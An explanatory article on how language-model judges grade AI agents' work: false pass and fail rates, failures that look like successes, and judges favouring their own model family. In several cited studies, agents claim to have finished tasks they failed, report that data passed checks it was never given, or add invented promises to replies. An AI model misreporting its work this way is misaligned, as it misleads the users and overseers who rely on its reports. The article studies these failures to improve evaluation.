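The phone study shows a similar effect of what the judge sees. GPT-5-mini failed 38.1% of successful attempts when it saw only the last screen, and 4.5% with a method that shows every screenshot. The two methods also use different prompts, but Wang and colleagues examined the errors and found that the most common cause under nearly every method was GPT-5-mini's reliance on the last screenshot. If an agent sets an alarm and then returns to the home screen, for example, a judge that relies on the last screenshot sees no alarm. However,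 f rose from 7.3% to 14.9% with the method that shows every screenshot.

Giving a judge more material does not always make it more accurate. GPT-5-mini was right 91.2% of the time with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% of the time with 192 very coarse ones, though both sets contained about the same amount of image data. Lù and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's precision was 64.5% when it was given only a screenshot of the final web page and 62.1% when it was also given a text description of the page's structure.

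The type of work also determines what a judge has to check. *WORLDBENCH*, a benchmark of office tasks in seven languages by Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026), checks spreadsheet cells, files and calendars with programs and uses a judge only for emails and notes. A program first fails any text that lacks a required keyword. The judge then reads the text and a list of criteria and answers yes or no. If an email task has no criteria of its own, the judge checks by default for a coherent message with a greeting, a clear and relevant body, a closing and a suitable tone. An email with the right keywords but a wrong claim could pass this default check, because the judge doesn't see the files that would expose the mistake.

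In *WORLDBENCH*, agents pass the model-judged checks on emails and notes less often than the programmatic checks on files and spreadsheet cells. Writing may be harder for the agents, or the judge may be strict. Pass rates from a single judge are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Failures that look like successes

Some failures are easy to recognise because the agent admits them, but others look like finished work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the environment shows that it has not.

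Advani studied 9,876 attempts at customer-service tasks from tau2-bench, a benchmark that compares the final state of the database with the required one. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed attempts by the wording of the agent's last message, such as "successfully" or "I cannot". The agent claimed success in 36% of them and admitted failure or handed the customer over in 44%, and the rest were ambiguous. A human check of 200 sorted failures confirmed the sorting for 91.5% of them.

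Five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) then judged a selection of 295 attempts with similar numbers of false successes, true successes and admitted failures. Each judge said whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was, and Advani turned these answers into a failure score. The measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a random false success a higher failure score than a random true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

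No judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.64 with any of the prompts, and many results were close to 0.5. Some prompts gave the judge a checklist or told it to go through the attempt turn by turn. Another gave it the benchmark's full specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, and the best result with that prompt was 0.63. The judges could barely tell false successes from true ones. These results do not give a value for f or m, because an AUROC covers every possible cut-off between pass and fail.

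A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs did much better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of attempts for review, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. These two percentages are not directly comparable, because the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's cases but about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of the false successes in its set by flagging 10% of the cases.

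Advani's explanation is that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher to attempts that ended with an admission of failure than to attempts that ended with a claim of success. This difference is weak support by itself, because an admission is good evidence that a task failed. In a more direct test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of admitted failures as confident claims of success, leaving the rest of the record unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 such attempts.

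The closing message cannot be the whole explanation. Removing it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64 and lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 0.57 to 0.55. These judges still had the tool calls and their results, but mostly failed to work out from them whether the agent had made the required change.

Advani repeated the test on AppWorld, a benchmark where coding agents write no closing message. All 200 attempts in that test had failed, and the agents had reported success in half of them. The best judge scored 0.54, but a judge that correctly failed every attempt with equal confidence would score 0.5. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often judges confuse failure with success.

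The main result is also limited because none of the five judge models is current and the sample contained far more false successes than a typical set of attempts. The same judges would probably do much better on admitted failures, so their overall f would be lower than these results suggest.

Other studies found similar weaknesses. When Mohammadi's judge could see every step, it caught all the skipped checks and wrong refunds, but only 18% of the runs in which the agent added an invented promise to a correct reply. It caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but flagged only one of the 42 runs with the other three. In the phone study, Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrongly passed 71 failed attempts under at least four of five judging methods. Its most common errors were accepting partial results and overlooking conditions such as "nearest" in a request for a car park.

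Agents also differ in how often their failures look plausible. In Advani's data, GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. A hypothetical judge that passed 80% of failures in which the agent claimed success and 10% of other failures would pass 19% of GPT-5.2's failures and 65% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. This would give Qwen3-Max-Thinking a large advantage even though the judge had no preference for either agent.

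## Whether a weaker judge makes tasks look easier

The concern about weak judges rests on a short argument:

1. To fail an attempt, a judge has to find a fault in it.
2. A weaker judge finds fewer faults.
3. A judge that finds no fault passes the attempt.
4. A weaker judge therefore passes more failed attempts, which raises the measured pass rate and makes the tasks look easier.

Here "weaker" means less capable in general, which researchers usually infer from a model's size, price or position in public rankings. If it meant only "worse at finding faults", step 2 would be true by definition and would not help an evaluator choose a judge.

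The argument leaves out the good attempts that a weaker judge wrongly fails. By the pass-rate formula, replacing a strong judge with a weaker one changes the score by

(1 − p)Δf − pΔm

where Δf and Δm are the increases in the false pass rate and the false fail rate. If f and m both go up by 10 percentage points, the score goes up by 6 at p = 0.20 and down by 6 at p = 0.80. A weaker judge can therefore make hard tasks look easier without being more lenient, simply by making more errors of both kinds.

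### Whether weaker judges miss more faults

A single wrong step can spoil a long attempt. In *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, an article from the web-agent company Browser Use, Zunic gives the example of an agent that has to collect listings under $2,000 but sets the price filter to $20,000 at step 34 of 160. Everything after that looks fine. A judge has to search for the mistake, and the same judge can find it on one run and miss it on the next. Zunic reports that when a judge grades the same attempt three times, it sometimes opens the right file on one run and gives a score of 10, while giving 96 on the other two.

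Omissions are harder still for a judge to catch, because nothing in the work points to them. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from employees' real requests to an agent at an AI start-up. One task supplied two workbooks, one full of error cells, and asked the agent to check the revenue and cost figures and analyse cash flow. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, delivered a tidy spreadsheet and reported that all the data had passed its checks. The judge gave it 0.66 out of 1, noting that it had neither dealt with the error cells nor analysed the cash flow. A judge that missed both omissions would probably have taken off few marks.

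Judges often miss faults in much shorter work too. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models each wrote feedback and then judged the feedback from all fourteen. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, the project page for the study, the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. That puts m below 4% and f above 75%. These figures must be averages, because one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, falls outside both ranges. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge.

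The table shows what such error rates would do to a benchmark score. It uses 96% and 25% for the average judge.

| Judge | m | f | Score if p = 0.30 | Score if p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 models | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The judge that catches more faults comes much closer than the other judge to the true pass rate on the harder benchmark, but is further from it on the easier one because it wrongly fails so much good work.

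The study shows that judges can miss most faults, but it gives little support to the claim that weaker judges miss more. A model's Elo rating did not predict how well it caught invalid feedback. But all fourteen models were among the best available at the time, so the study could not show how a much weaker model would compare.

A judge might also miss a fault because it does not know the right answer. Krumdick and colleagues examine this in *No Free Labels*, using 1,200 model responses that people had labelled for correctness. Some of the questions concern finance, including one that asks the model to compare the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting an ownership interest. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, judges performed poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Their agreement with the human labels improved greatly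 when they were given a good answer written by a person.

This supports step 2, although a poor judge can fail too many answers as well as pass too many. It also suggests that a good rubric can make up for some of what a judge does not know. For example, one criterion in the GDP.xlsx task about housebound patients requires all eight codes. A judge that could not have found those codes in the workbook can still see that an answer with three codes is incomplete.

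*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges of four sizes from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, and raised it by less on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. After a correction for multiple testing, no other increase between neighbouring sizes made a significant difference, and neither did any change between successive versions of MiniMax's M2 model. On the study's other two datasets, the largest Qwen3 judge scored slightly below the smallest.

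An evaluator who upgrades to the next model in a series may therefore gain little. Larger differences in capability can still matter. On LLMBar, GLM-5.1, the best judge in the study, reached 90%, while the largest Qwen3 model reached 68%.

In three of the four datasets, judges choose the better of two answers. There is no pass mark, so these choices cannot show whether a judge is lenient. Yang and colleagues did find that weaker judges depend more on appearance. The measured bias towards answers padded with harmless filler was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. An agent's long, polished but incomplete report might mislead a small judge in the same way, though the study did not test agents' work.

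### What a judge does when it finds no fault

Step 3 treats a pass as the default verdict, but that depends on the criterion. A judge that finds no invented figures will pass work under a criterion that forbids them, while a judge that overlooks a required fact will fail the work. A judge can also fail work because it cannot check a claim. Zunic reports that Browser Use's judge began to reject correct answers when the system cut files short before passing them to it, because true claims without their evidence looked just like invented ones.

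Such errors can be common on hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the automatic graders that developers use in reinforcement learning, cites a grader that works without a reference answer and rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. This weakens step 3, but the conclusion can still hold. If 10% of attempts at the hardest problems truly succeed, an m of 49% lowers the score by only 4.9 points. A false pass rate of 5.4% would offset that, and a higher one would still make the problems look easier than they are.

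A benchmark can also remove the advantage that agents get from a default pass. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents abstain when they should. In one task in each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task contains a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, that means the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent gets credit for the pair only if it handles both tasks correctly.

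In 132 of the pairs, the user asks only for information, and a GPT-5.4 judge alone decides whether the agent acted or held back. Suppose a weaker judge decided that the agent had completed the job in every response. It would pass every version where the agent should act and fail every version where the agent should hold back, so every agent would score zero on these pairs. In the other 131 pairs, a program also checks whether the agent made the critical change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, so the judge cannot pass an agent that got this wrong. With this design, a judge that readily accepts responses as successful makes the benchmark look harder.

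Weaker judges may also be less consistent without being more lenient. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed details of the scoring instructions and kept the responses the same. Listing the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of 1 up to 5 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-8B on a set of 2,780 responses. But adding a reference answer worth 5 points changed more of GPT-4o's scores on the same set (46%) than of Qwen3-8B's (36%). Erratic scores can be too high or too low, so they make tasks look easier mainly where most attempts fail.

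### Scores from different judges on the same work

Evaluators can also test the conclusion directly by having several judges score the same finished work. Zhong and colleagues did this with the files that 32 combinations of models and agent software had produced on 120 tasks. Less capable judges generally gave higher scores than strong ones. The capable judges ranked the systems in broadly the same order, differing mostly in the middle of the ranking. On text, GPT-5.4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with those of the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The correlation was 0.87 on work shown to the judges as images.

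This is the closest match to the argument's conclusion on agentic work. But Zhong and colleagues do not explain how they ranked the judges by capability. They show the judges' scores in heatmaps and do not report the average difference.

A higher score is also not always a less accurate one. People scored 48 of the outputs, and their averages differed from Sonnet 4.6's in opposite directions:

| Output | Number | Human average | Sonnet 4.6 average | Rank correlation |
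|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 24 | 0.476 | 0.504 | 0.79 |
| Viewed as images | 24 | 0.666 | 0.492 | −0.26 |

Sonnet 4.6 scored slides, spreadsheets and other work that it viewed as images far more harshly than people did, so a more lenient judge might have come closer to the human average. Its scores for these outputs also didn't follow the human ranking. The correlation was −0.26, which can't be distinguished from zero with only 24 outputs. Sonnet 4.6 was therefore harsh on the work it graded least accurately, the opposite of what we would expect if poor grading led to high scores.

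Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring had mixed results. The table groups the audit's judges by price, a rough guide to capability, and averages their published severity figures. Negative numbers mean the judges gave lower scores than the human graders.

| Price of judge | Portuguese essays (points out of 1000) | English essays (% of score range) |
|---|---|---|
| Low (6 judges) | −62 | −20.2 |
| Middle (4 judges, 3 in English) | −102 | −18.9 |
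| High (2 judges) | −137 | −17.5 |

The cheaper judges were more lenient in Portuguese, as the argument predicts, but slightly more severe in English. Differences within a group were also larger than those between groups. On the Portuguese essays, the average scores of the six cheapest judges ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 148 points below. Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest of the Claude judges, was 81 points more severe than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on those essays, and was the most severe of all eleven judges in English.

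The wording of the rubric mattered too. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the English rubric, the order of the judges from lenient to severe changed considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.56 between the two versions. The order was more stable in Portuguese, at 0.89. Rewording a rubric doesn't change a model's capability, so capability cannot be the only source of severity.

A judge's severity can determine whether an essay passes, but Sunkavalli could not show that it matters for choosing a judge. Correcting for severity reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges when they were ranked by agreement with human scores. The largest reversal was 0.029, far below the 0.107 that chance could produce. This result does not cover rankings of essays or agents.

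Two strong judges can also disagree about how high the standard should be. *FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft benchmark of finance tasks, compared GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges of the same answers from an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.2 was significantly stricter in 14 of 18 combinations of task type and quality measure. The largest differences were for clarity, at 0.10 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clarity criteria discourage vague words such as "strong" used without a figure, and two judges could both notice such a word but disagree about how much it matters.

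The two judges agreed much more closely on the accuracy of answers drawn from company records, where GPT-5.2 gave scores 0.037 lower and the rank correlation was 0.94. Adding this difference to the Claude Haiku 4.5 agent's accuracy score would raise it from 0.41 to about 0.45, still far below the best agent's 0.77. Pauli and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge does not affect the ranking of providers, but they compared the judges on answers from only one provider's model, which is not enough to establish that. Opus 4.6 was also grading a model from its own family, which may partly explain its leniency.

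Strong judges, too, can be more lenient than people. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, used GPT-5.4 to grade answers from the far smaller Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5.4's correctness scores averaged 1.442 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.240 for the human raters. It agreed with them barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.14).

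The widest spread in pass rates comes from Browser Use's data. Eleven judges graded 104 finished runs, and Zunic reports that the most lenient judge passed 83.7% of them and the strictest 62.5%, a difference of 22 runs. All eleven agreed on 57 runs. Zunic does not name the judges, so readers cannot check whether the lenient ones were less capable. The company had human labels for all 104 runs, but Zunic does not give the human pass rate, which would show whether the lenient or the strict judges were closer to the truth.

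Capability is unlikely to explain the whole spread. In another test, Zunic had one judge grade the same runs four times, changing only a setting that should not have mattered. The pass rate varied by 20 percentage points, almost as much as across the eleven judges. The judge's scores on a scale from 0 to 100 moved by only half a point, which suggests that many runs were close to the line between pass and fail.

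The judges sometimes disagreed about what a task allowed. In one run the agent had to open a recommended online space and report how many followers one of its top contributors had. The page of recommendations required a login, so the agent chose a different public space and correctly reported 227 followers. Given the same evidence, five judges accepted the substitute and passed the run, while six rejected it and failed the run.

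### When agents improve and the judge stays the same

An evaluator who wants to track progress might use the same judge for every new agent. This avoids differences in severity between judges, but the judge's error rates can still change with the work it grades. If better agents fail in ways that are harder to spot, f will rise, and the benchmark will seem to get easier faster than it really does.

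*Variation in Verification* (2025) comes closest to measuring this. The study had language models check weak and strong models' solutions to reasoning problems. Strong models fail less often and on harder problems, which could distort the comparison, so the study measured error detection only on problems where every model had produced at least one wrong solution. The checkers missed more errors when the solutions came from stronger models.

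Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to notice. Strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it to a well-organised wrong answer. The checkers also accepted correct solutions more often when they came from stronger models. So f rose and m fell as the models improved, and both changes push scores up.

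The effect can be large. *Checking the Checkers* cites a grader without a reference answer that rejected 68% of wrong responses from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones, so the share of wrong responses it accepted (f) rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If the grader also rejected 5% of correct responses (m = 0.05), that change would raise an agent's score from 0.38 to 0.84 even if its true success rate stayed at 0.10.

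A smaller change in f would still distort a trend. Suppose agents' true success rate rises from 0.20 to 0.40 while m stays at 0.05. If f stayed at 0.10, the score would rise 17 points, from 0.27 to 0.44, slightly less than the true gain of 20 points. If f rose from 0.10 to 0.25, the score would reach 0.53, a gain of 26 points, of which 9 would come from failures the judge no longer catches.

Agentic tasks may not follow the same pattern. A judge that checks a database or compares the work with a detailed rubric relies less on how plausible the work looks. Agents might also become more candid about their failures, as GPT-5.2 was in Advani's customer-service data. But a long trajectory has more places where a judge could miss a mistake than a solution to a reasoning problem does.

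Nobody appears to have measured the effect on an agentic benchmark. A direct test would use the same judge throughout, have experts label failed attempts from several generations of agents, and calculate f for each generation. Benchmark scores cannot replace those labels, because a score can rise when agents succeed more often or when they fail more convincingly. Research on training has a similar gap. *Checking the Checkers* warns that tests on fixed sets of responses may understate how often a model in training produces wrong answers that its grader accepts, and notes that no study has measured this directly.

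Moving to a newer judge may catch more of these failures, but it can also shift the whole scale. Sunkavalli compared five older judges with their successors on the Portuguese essays:

| Change of judge | Change in average score (out of 1000) |
|---|---|
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |

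Two of the newer judges were more lenient than the models they replaced, and three were stricter. If a school switched judges from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two equally able groups of students, the later group's essays would score 133 points lower.

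## How to tell family preference from a real difference in quality

Suppose a Claude judge gives agents built on Claude models an average of 80 points out of 100 and agents built on GPT models an average of 70. Five effects can contribute to scores like these:

- *Self-preference*: the judge overrates its own model's work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) uses human opinion as the standard, so a model shows self-preference if it rates its own text higher where people see equal quality.
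- *Family preference*: the judge does the same for related models, as when Claude Opus 5.5 overrates an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5.
- *General leniency*: the judge scores everyone high, which raises both the 80 and the 70.
- *A taste for a style*: the judge likes, say, short summaries with tables, and Claude agents happen to write that way. A GPT agent that adopted the style would get the same bonus.
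- *A correct judgement*: the Claude agents did better work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested judges on tasks with verifiable answers and found that much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified in this way.

Labels saying who produced the work can also change a judge's scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as someone else's, whoever had really done it. When the judges weren't told who had done the work, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and severity. An evaluator who wants to measure a preference for the work itself therefore has to hide who produced it.

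### Reading a score table by row and by column

A simple model of the score separates most of these effects:

S(j, c) = overall mean + judge effect + candidate effect + interaction

S(j, c) is the average score that judge j gives candidate c, which can be a single agent or all the agents from one family. The judge effect is how lenient or severe the judge is towards all candidates. The candidate effect is how far above or below average the judges as a group rate the candidate. The interaction is how much this judge raises or lowers this candidate's score beyond those two effects. Family preference is the interaction when judge and candidate come from the same family, and self-preference is the interaction when they are the same model.

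Here are the scores from the opening example with a second judge and a third family of agents added:

| Judge | Claude agents | GPT agents | Gemini agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80 | 70 | 65 |
| GPT | 72 | 66 | 60 |

The Claude judge scores Claude agents 10 points higher than GPT agents. General leniency can't explain this gap, because it would raise both groups' scores equally. The gap could come from family bias, better work or both. The GPT judge also scores the Claude agents higher, by 6 points, which suggests that better work explains much of the gap.

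Comparing the two judges' scores for the same agent removes the effect of quality, because both judges graded the same work. The Claude judge scores the Claude agents 8 points higher than the GPT judge does. But it also scores the other agents higher, so some of the 8 points are general leniency.

If a judge has to choose between two answers, its leniency does not affect the result, because it cannot pick both. Comparing judges on the same candidate is then enough to isolate the interaction between judge and candidate.

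### Four families judging each other

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this setup with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One model from each family answered 194 chat prompts. A judge from each family then compared the answers from all six pairs of families, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements (194 × 6 × 2 × 4). No judge graded its own answers, so the study measures family preference rather than self-preference.

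A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If a judge picks a different winner when the order of the answers changes, each answer gets 0.5. A family's support from a judge is its average score over these comparisons. The four support values from any one judge add up to 2, however lenient the judge is.

The naive measure of family preference takes a judge's support for its own family and subtracts its average support for the other three. The corrected measure takes the same starting value and subtracts the average support that the other three judges gave that family. If t is the family's candidate effect and w is its interaction with its own judge, then

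naive measure = (4/3)(t + w)

corrected measure = (4/3)w

The factor 4/3 appears because each effect is a deviation from the average. If one family's effect is t, the other three must average −t/3, so the difference is 4t/3. The same holds for w. The naive measure includes t, so it makes a strong family's judge look biased and can hide the bias of a weak family's judge.

| Family | Support from own judge | Average support from other judges | Naive | Corrected (95% interval) |
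|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.102) |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.06 | 0.034 (0.007 to 0.060) |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.06 | 0.084 (0.056 to 0.111) |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.103) |

Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The naive measure makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look neutral, but their corrected values are the same. Across the four families, the naive measure correlates at 0.95 with answer strength.

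The average corrected value is 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points of support. Part of this comes from the other families' judges. When a Qwen judge favours Qwen over Yi, it lowers Yi's support, so the Yi judge's support for Yi looks higher by comparison. If all four judges raised their own family's support by the same amount, an average of 0.067 would mean an increase of about 5 points each.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Without the Qwen judge, the average falls to 0.037. The judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Those pairs count as ties, which hides any preference in them. In the remaining pairs the average was 0.211, but these come disproportionately from the judges least sensitive to order. A repeat with smaller judges gave 0.066 overall, although the intervals for Qwen and Llama reached zero.

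Awuni and colleagues also checked the result against human opinion. Two annotators, who did not know which models had written the answers, agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and 248 of these had usable verdicts from all four judges. Adding the human verdict to a regression on this set changed the coefficient for sharing a family with the judge from 0.370 to 0.382 on the log-odds scale.

Controlling for the human verdicts could hardly have changed the coefficient, so the lack of change is not strong evidence that quality does not explain the effect. All four judges graded each pair, so the human verdict on an answer is the same whether or not the judge is from the same family as the model that wrote it. The design had therefore already controlled for quality. The human verdicts would be more useful for testing whether a family's own judge agrees with people more or less often than the other judges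 do about that family's answers.

Another regression included how predictable the text is to each judge, a property that does differ between judges. Each judge model calculated the probability of the first 400 characters of every answer, token by token (a token is a word or part of one). The typical probability per token was about 50% for answers from the judge's own family and 25% for the others. Adding predictability to the regression lowered the family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%.

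Awuni and colleagues call this result descriptive and do not claim that predictability causes the preference. A common cause could both make a related model's text easier to predict and lead the judge to favor it, and coefficients in this kind of regression can change just because the evaluator adds a variable. The study covers only chat answers, so it shows how to measure family preference but not how large that preference is on agentic tasks.

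### The difference of differences

Agent benchmarks more often use absolute scores, where leniency does not drop out. With two judges, an evaluator can remove both leniency and quality by subtracting twice. Let w_C be the points that a Claude judge adds for Claude agents and w_G the points that a GPT judge adds for GPT agents, and assume no other interactions. If t_C and t_G are the candidate effects, the judges report these leads for the Claude agents:

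Claude judge: t_C − t_G + w_C

GPT judge: t_C − t_G − w_G

Subtracting the second lead from the first gives w_C + w_G, which is 10 − 6 = 4 points in the example table. But the 4 points could all come from the Claude judge, all from the GPT judge, or partly from each.

Scores for agents from a third family, such as Gemini, can separate w_C from w_G. If the Gemini agents have candidate effect t_N, the Claude agents lead them by t_C − t_N + w_C under the Claude judge and by t_C − t_N under the GPT judge. Subtracting the second lead from the first leaves w_C, which is (80 − 65) − (72 − 60) = 3 points in the table. The same calculation for the GPT agents gives w_G = (66 − 60) − (70 − 65) = 1 point.

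*Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents understand the state of a project, shows what can go wrong without a judge from a third family. On one type of question, an agent built on Claude led a GPT agent by 18.2 points under a GPT judge and by 12.2 points under a Claude judge. The paper concludes that there is no sign of the GPT judge favouring GPT answers. However, the change in the lead (12.2 − 18.2 = −6.0 points) is the sum of each judge's preference for its own family, so it can't isolate the GPT judge's preference. The GPT judge could have added 2 points to the GPT agent's score while the Claude judge took 8 off the Claude agent's. The comparison also rests on only 28 questions, so chance may explain some of the difference.

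A milder version of the problem occurs when the comparison group includes some agents from the rival judge's family. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared Claude and GPT judges on customer-service agents and found a difference of differences of 0.75 points on a 7-point scale in favour of Claude agents. The comparison group was all the non-Claude agents, including some from OpenAI. If OpenAI's agents made up a share x of that group, the difference of differences measures w_C + x·w_G, where w_C is the Claude judge's preference for Claude agents and w_G is the GPT judge's preference for GPT agents. The GPT judge's preference would therefore look like extra preference by the Claude judge.

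Agents from a third family may not be neutral either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers use similar training data or train one model on another's outputs. The calculation would also count a GPT judge's bias against Claude agents as preference by the Claude judge. A judge from a third family would help reveal this.

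### Scores near the top of the scale

The additive model assumes that a lenient judge adds the same number of points to every score, which is impossible for scores near 100%. Suppose one judge passes two agents on 50% and 90% of attempts, and a second judge is one logit more lenient towards both. The second judge would pass them on 73% and 96%. The stronger agent's lead falls from 40 points to 23, although neither judge has a preference. If the stricter judge came from the stronger agent's family, an evaluator could mistake the 17-point difference for family preference.

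Using log-odds, as the Rasch model does, removes the problem in this example. It cannot help when a judge gives most of the work the maximum score, because the judge has then recorded no differences among those pieces. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), for example, nine models scored one another's answers to 596 prompts, and most of the average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0.

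Judges may also spread their scores differently. Bodhwani and colleagues call their 0.75 scale-invariant, but while the GPT judge's general harshness, about 0.8 points, cancels out, a difference in spread would not. Suppose an agent that always succeeds scores 5 points higher than one that always fails under the Claude judge, and only 4 points higher under the GPT judge. If the Claude agents succeed 30 percentage points more often than the rest, they would lead by 1.5 points under the Claude judge and 1.2 under the GPT judge, a difference of 0.3 points even if neither judge prefers its own family.

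Spiliopoulou and colleagues deal with this by estimating each judge's sensitivity to quality, using human ratings as the reference:

judge's score = constant + leniency + sensitivity × human score + self-preference + family preference + error

Another term in the regression accounts for differences between the qualities being scored, such as helpfulness and conciseness. The regression estimates how much higher a judge scores a related model's answer than an unrelated model's answer when people rated the two equally good. The paper acknowledges that this cannot distinguish family preference from favoring a style that people don't favor. If a judge scores long answers higher than people do, and related models write long answers, the regression would count the extra points as family preference.

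To separate style from family, an evaluator could rewrite work by models in the judge's family in a different style, keeping the content, and rewrite unrelated models' work in the family's style. If the higher scores follow the style, the judge is favoring the style rather than the family. Awuni and colleagues tried a simpler check by adding a general measure of similarity in style and meaning to their regression. The measure did not predict support, but it did not capture specific habits such as lists, formatting or hedging.

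### When the judge knows its family's work better

A positive interaction shows that a judge scores models from its own family more generously than other judges do, but not which judges are right. The judge might be better able to follow how those models work, and so recognise correct solutions that other judges reject.

Suppose a judge has m = f = 0.05 for agents from its own family and m = f = 0.20 for all others, while a second judge has m = f = 0.20 for everyone. Two agents, one from the first judge's family, are equally good:

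| True success rate of both agents | First judge, related agent | First judge, unrelated agent | Second judge, either agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The difference of differences is +9 points on the easy benchmark and −9 on the hard one. The first judge is more accurate about its relative's work, which makes it appear to favour the relative on the easy benchmark and penalise it on the hard one. The ranking is still unfair, because two equally good agents get different scores.

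Reference labels can show whether a judge is more accurate on related agents or favours them. Greater accuracy lowers both m, the rate at which the judge fails correct work, and f, the rate at which it passes incorrect work. Favouritism lowers m or raises f. Pombal and colleagues use tasks that a program can check and divide a judge's false pass rate for related models by its average rate for unrelated ones. General leniency raises both rates, so a ratio above 1 suggests family preference. They calculate a separate ratio for the judge's own work.

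A large ratio can still have a small effect on scores. GPT-5's ratio for its own work was about 20 on one coding benchmark, although 97% of its verdicts there were correct. For example, if f rose from 0.1% to 2%, the ratio would be 20, but the pass rate would rise by at most 1.9 points.

The ratio can also be misleading because models fail in different ways. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reanalysed the web agents' attempts collected by Lù and colleagues and compared failures on the same tasks. All 15 graders accepted the Llama agent's failures less often than other agents' failures, by an average of 6.7 points. The Llama agent was the weakest, and its failures were probably easier to spot. The Llama judge's gap of 7.9 points may therefore not be a bias against its own family. Every grader also accepted more failures from the strongest agent, which ran on Claude, so a Claude judge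 that does this may have no family preference.

Li found the same pattern in coding, where three judges graded 35 agents' solutions to 250 software issues. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed solutions from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. This is direct evidence from an agentic benchmark that better agents' failures can be harder for the same judge to catch. An evaluator should therefore compare how often related and unrelated judges pass the same failed attempts, and not rely on one judge's rates for different agents.

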